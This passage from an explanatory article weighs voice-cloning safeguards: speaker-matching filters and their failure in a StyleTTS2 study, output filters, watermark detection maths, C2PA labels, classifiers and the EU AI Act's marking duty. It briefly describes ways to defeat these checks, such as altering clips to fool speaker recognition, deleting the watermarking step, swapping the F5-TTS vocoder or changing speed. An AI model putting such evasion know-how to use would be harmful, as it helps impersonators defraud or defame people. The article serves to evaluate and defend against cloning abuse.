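A provider could add anyone who asks to its list. To be added, Anna would have to supply a recording, and the provider would have to keep at least a speaker vector calculated from it.

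### A filter that replaced almost everyone

The StyleTTS2 study shows that a filter can fail badly when it doesn't recognise speakers reliably. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that compared each reference recording with all the recordings of the erased speakers. If any comparison scored above 0.86, the verifier's default threshold, the filter replaced the reference with a retained speaker's recording. They also tested the perfect filter described earlier, which is given each speaker's identity.

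| Speakers on the list | Retained, original model | Retained, default filter | Erased, default filter | AUC, default filter | AUC, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

The middle three columns give the similarity between the output and the reference the user supplied. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation.

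The default filter lowered similarity to a single erased speaker to 0.63, the same as the perfect filter, although Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that it provides "little privacy benefit" in this case. It also lowered average similarity for retained speakers to 0.63. If a replaced reference gives a similarity of 0.63 and an untouched one gives 0.87, the filter must have replaced nearly every retained speaker's recording. Anna would be safe from impersonation, but hardly anyone else could use the service to copy their own voice.

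This may have happened because some strangers' voices score higher than some clones, which is also why the perfect filter's AUC is only about 0.90. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and strangers' scores vary at least as much as clones' scores, roughly 4 to 11 per cent of strangers score above 0.86.

The filter made this worse by requiring only one match among all of an erased speaker's recordings. Suppose each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false match and the list holds 50 recordings of one person. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

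1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

Recordings of one person resemble each other, so the true figure should be lower. A fault in the software may also have contributed. The filter required substitutes that scored below 0.86, and few should have qualified if almost every retained recording scored above that.

Raising the threshold may not solve the problem, because clones made by the unmodified model score about 0.88 against the erased speaker's references. A threshold far above 0.86 would probably miss many genuine recordings of the person too. A provider could instead compare each reference with an average vector for each protected person, or use a verifier that distinguishes more clearly between different speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried only the default threshold, so their result doesn't show how well a tuned filter would work.

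With 15 or 100 speakers on the list, the perfect filter separated the two groups better than any of the retraining methods, so better recognition could make filtering very effective. TruS needs the same recognition step and a provider that runs the model.

### Checking the output as well

An impersonator might alter Anna's clip so that the filter doesn't recognise her but the generator still copies her. Lertpetchpun and colleagues cite two studies of attacks that fool speaker recognition systems. A filter on the output compares the finished speech with the protected voices and withholds it if it finds a match. This filter is harder to fool because the impersonator controls the generated speech only indirectly.

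Some requests have no reference recording to check. OpenAI also lets all customers of its programming interface create a voice from a written description of qualities such as pitch, accent and texture, without a consent recording. It tells users not to request imitations of named people and warns that the voices may not be unique. A description is a much cruder way to copy Anna's voice than a clip, but if the result did sound like her, only a check on the output could catch it.

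An output filter uses more computing and can delay live speech, since the verifier needs some of the audio before it can check the voice. It could also block Anna's sister Beth from cloning her own voice, even after Beth had passed a consent check.

Brookman also recommends filtering the text to block phrases that fraudsters commonly use. That could stop a fake plea for bail money in anyone's voice, even if that person never joined a list. It wouldn't stop someone from making Anna appear to insult a colleague, and it could block a novelist writing about a scam.

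All these filters run outside the model, so a user who has the weights can skip them. A company can sometimes keep some control over software it distributes. ElevenLabs, for example, applies its policy to customers who run its products on their own premises. But a contract alone doesn't prevent cloning, and a fraudster who downloads a public model may ignore its terms.

### How a watermark works

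A watermark is a faint pattern that software hides in the generated sound. In a simple version, the software makes a secret sequence w of +1s and −1s, one for each audio sample, and adds a small multiple of it to the speech x:

y = x + εw

To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each sample of the recording by the matching entry of w and averages the results over all n samples. For marked speech, the average is

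ε + (1/n) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The second term comes from the speech itself and tends towards zero because w is random. If the speech has standard deviation σ, this term's standard deviation is σ/√n.

Suppose ε is 0.02σ. Ten seconds of audio at 24,000 samples a second gives n = 240,000, so the random term has a standard deviation of about 0.002σ and the mark is 9.8 standard deviations above zero. A detector with a threshold of 4 standard deviations would almost always find the mark and would flag about one unmarked recording in 30,000.

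If compression halves the strength of the mark to 4.9 standard deviations, the detector finds it only about 82 per cent of the time. The mark is also harder to detect in shorter clips. In one second of uncompressed speech, it reaches only 3.1 standard deviations, so the detector would miss it more often than not. Slightly changing the speed could hide the mark completely from this detector, because the samples would no longer line up with w.

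Developers can use trained networks to embed and detect a stronger or more flexible watermark, but they still have to balance audibility, false alarms and survival after editing. A single reliability figure is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate, the length of the clip and the type of editing, such as MP3 compression, a phone call or playback through a loudspeaker. Neither OpenAI's guide to custom voices nor ElevenLabs' safety page gives such figures, so a listener shouldn't treat the absence of a detected watermark as evidence that a recording is genuine.

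### Labels, classifiers and late warnings

ElevenLabs also uses C2PA, an open standard that attaches signed data to a file to show where it came from. Software can verify the signature exactly, but anyone can make a copy without it by playing the sound aloud and recording it. OpenAI tells customers to preserve such labels and watermarks, but impersonators have reason to remove them.

A classifier can look for traces of a generator in audio that has no watermark. After the Biden robocall, Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs' classifier gave an 84 per cent match between the audio and the company's technology. The security firm Pindrop had first cleaned up the recording, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would have done on the original phone audio. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, but voters had already received the calls.

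Lee and colleagues object to watermarks because they can only be used to verify or trace speech after the model has generated it. Detection can still help before the harm is complete if a phone company or bank checks the audio during a call. But people may not believe the warning. One Consumer Reports member went to the bank for $5,000 after hearing what sounded like a grandson in trouble. The teller said it was a scam, but the member was still sure of the voice and didn't believe her.

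A watermark is more useful to Anna as evidence. It could help her show that she didn't make an offensive recording, or help investigators find the account that produced it. Brookman recommends that companies collect credit card details for the same purpose. The watermark has little effect on other speakers, because they can still clone their own voices.

Users can easily remove watermarking from a published model. If the developer's code adds the mark after generation, a user can delete that step. A developer could instead train the network that produces the final sound to add the mark, which would take more effort to undo. In F5-TTS, though, that network is a separate vocoder, which a user could replace with one that adds no mark.

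### Legal duties to mark synthetic audio

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking method must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. As passed in 2024, the act applied this requirement from August 2026.

Those who use a system to make a deepfake have a separate duty to disclose that the content is artificial. Deepfakes include realistic fake audio of an existing person. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

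The act exempts many freely licensed systems from its other requirements but not from Article 50, so releasing a speech generator as open source doesn't exempt the developer from the marking duty. Enforcement is harder once a private user has removed the mark on their own computer.

These duties concern whether listeners know that speech is synthetic, not whether the speaker consented to the cloning. A provider could correctly mark every clone of Anna's voice and still violate her rights over it.

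### What the provider can offer Anna

| Safeguard | What it stops | Who bears the burden | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Clones of anyone who hasn't agreed, unless someone fakes the statement | Genuine users, above all those who can't speak | Users can skip it |
| Blocked-voice list with a reference filter | Clones from clips that the software matches to a listed person | People who sound alike, and listed people who must supply a recording | Users can skip it |
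| Output filter | Speech that matches a listed voice, however the user requested it | People who sound alike, and users who need speech without delay | Users can skip it |
| Watermark or label | No speech, but it can help expose or trace a fake | Mostly the provider | Users can usually remove it |
| Removal from the weights | Clones from ordinary clips of the erased speaker, to a degree that depends on the method and the model | Retained speakers, whose copies may get worse | It stays in the released copy, but further training or an older copy can restore the voice |

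There is a strong case for a consent check and a filter if the provider keeps the model on its own servers. The provider can update the filter the same day Anna asks, and make exceptions for Beth or for a company that Anna licenses. ElevenLabs' clones work only on its own platform, so the company can disable an unauthorised one after a complaint. Retraining the model to remove a voice takes hours or days, can make everyone else's clones worse, and has yet to work well for 100 people. If users can't access the weights, it offers Anna little beyond what a good filter does.

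These advantages depend on the provider running the checks. Brookman observes that most fraudsters use commercial tools rather than build their own, so better safeguards at a few popular companies could prevent a lot of harm. His organisation's test shows that companies may not adopt such safeguards voluntarily.

Removal from the weights is the only safeguard in the table that aims to keep a published model from producing the voice. It can't stop someone from training the voice back in, but it would still apply in services that companies build on the model without adding their own checks. If Anna's voice were missing from every freely available generator, an impersonator would also find it harder to fake her consent on a hosted service.

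This protection depends on Anna asking before the model's release, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
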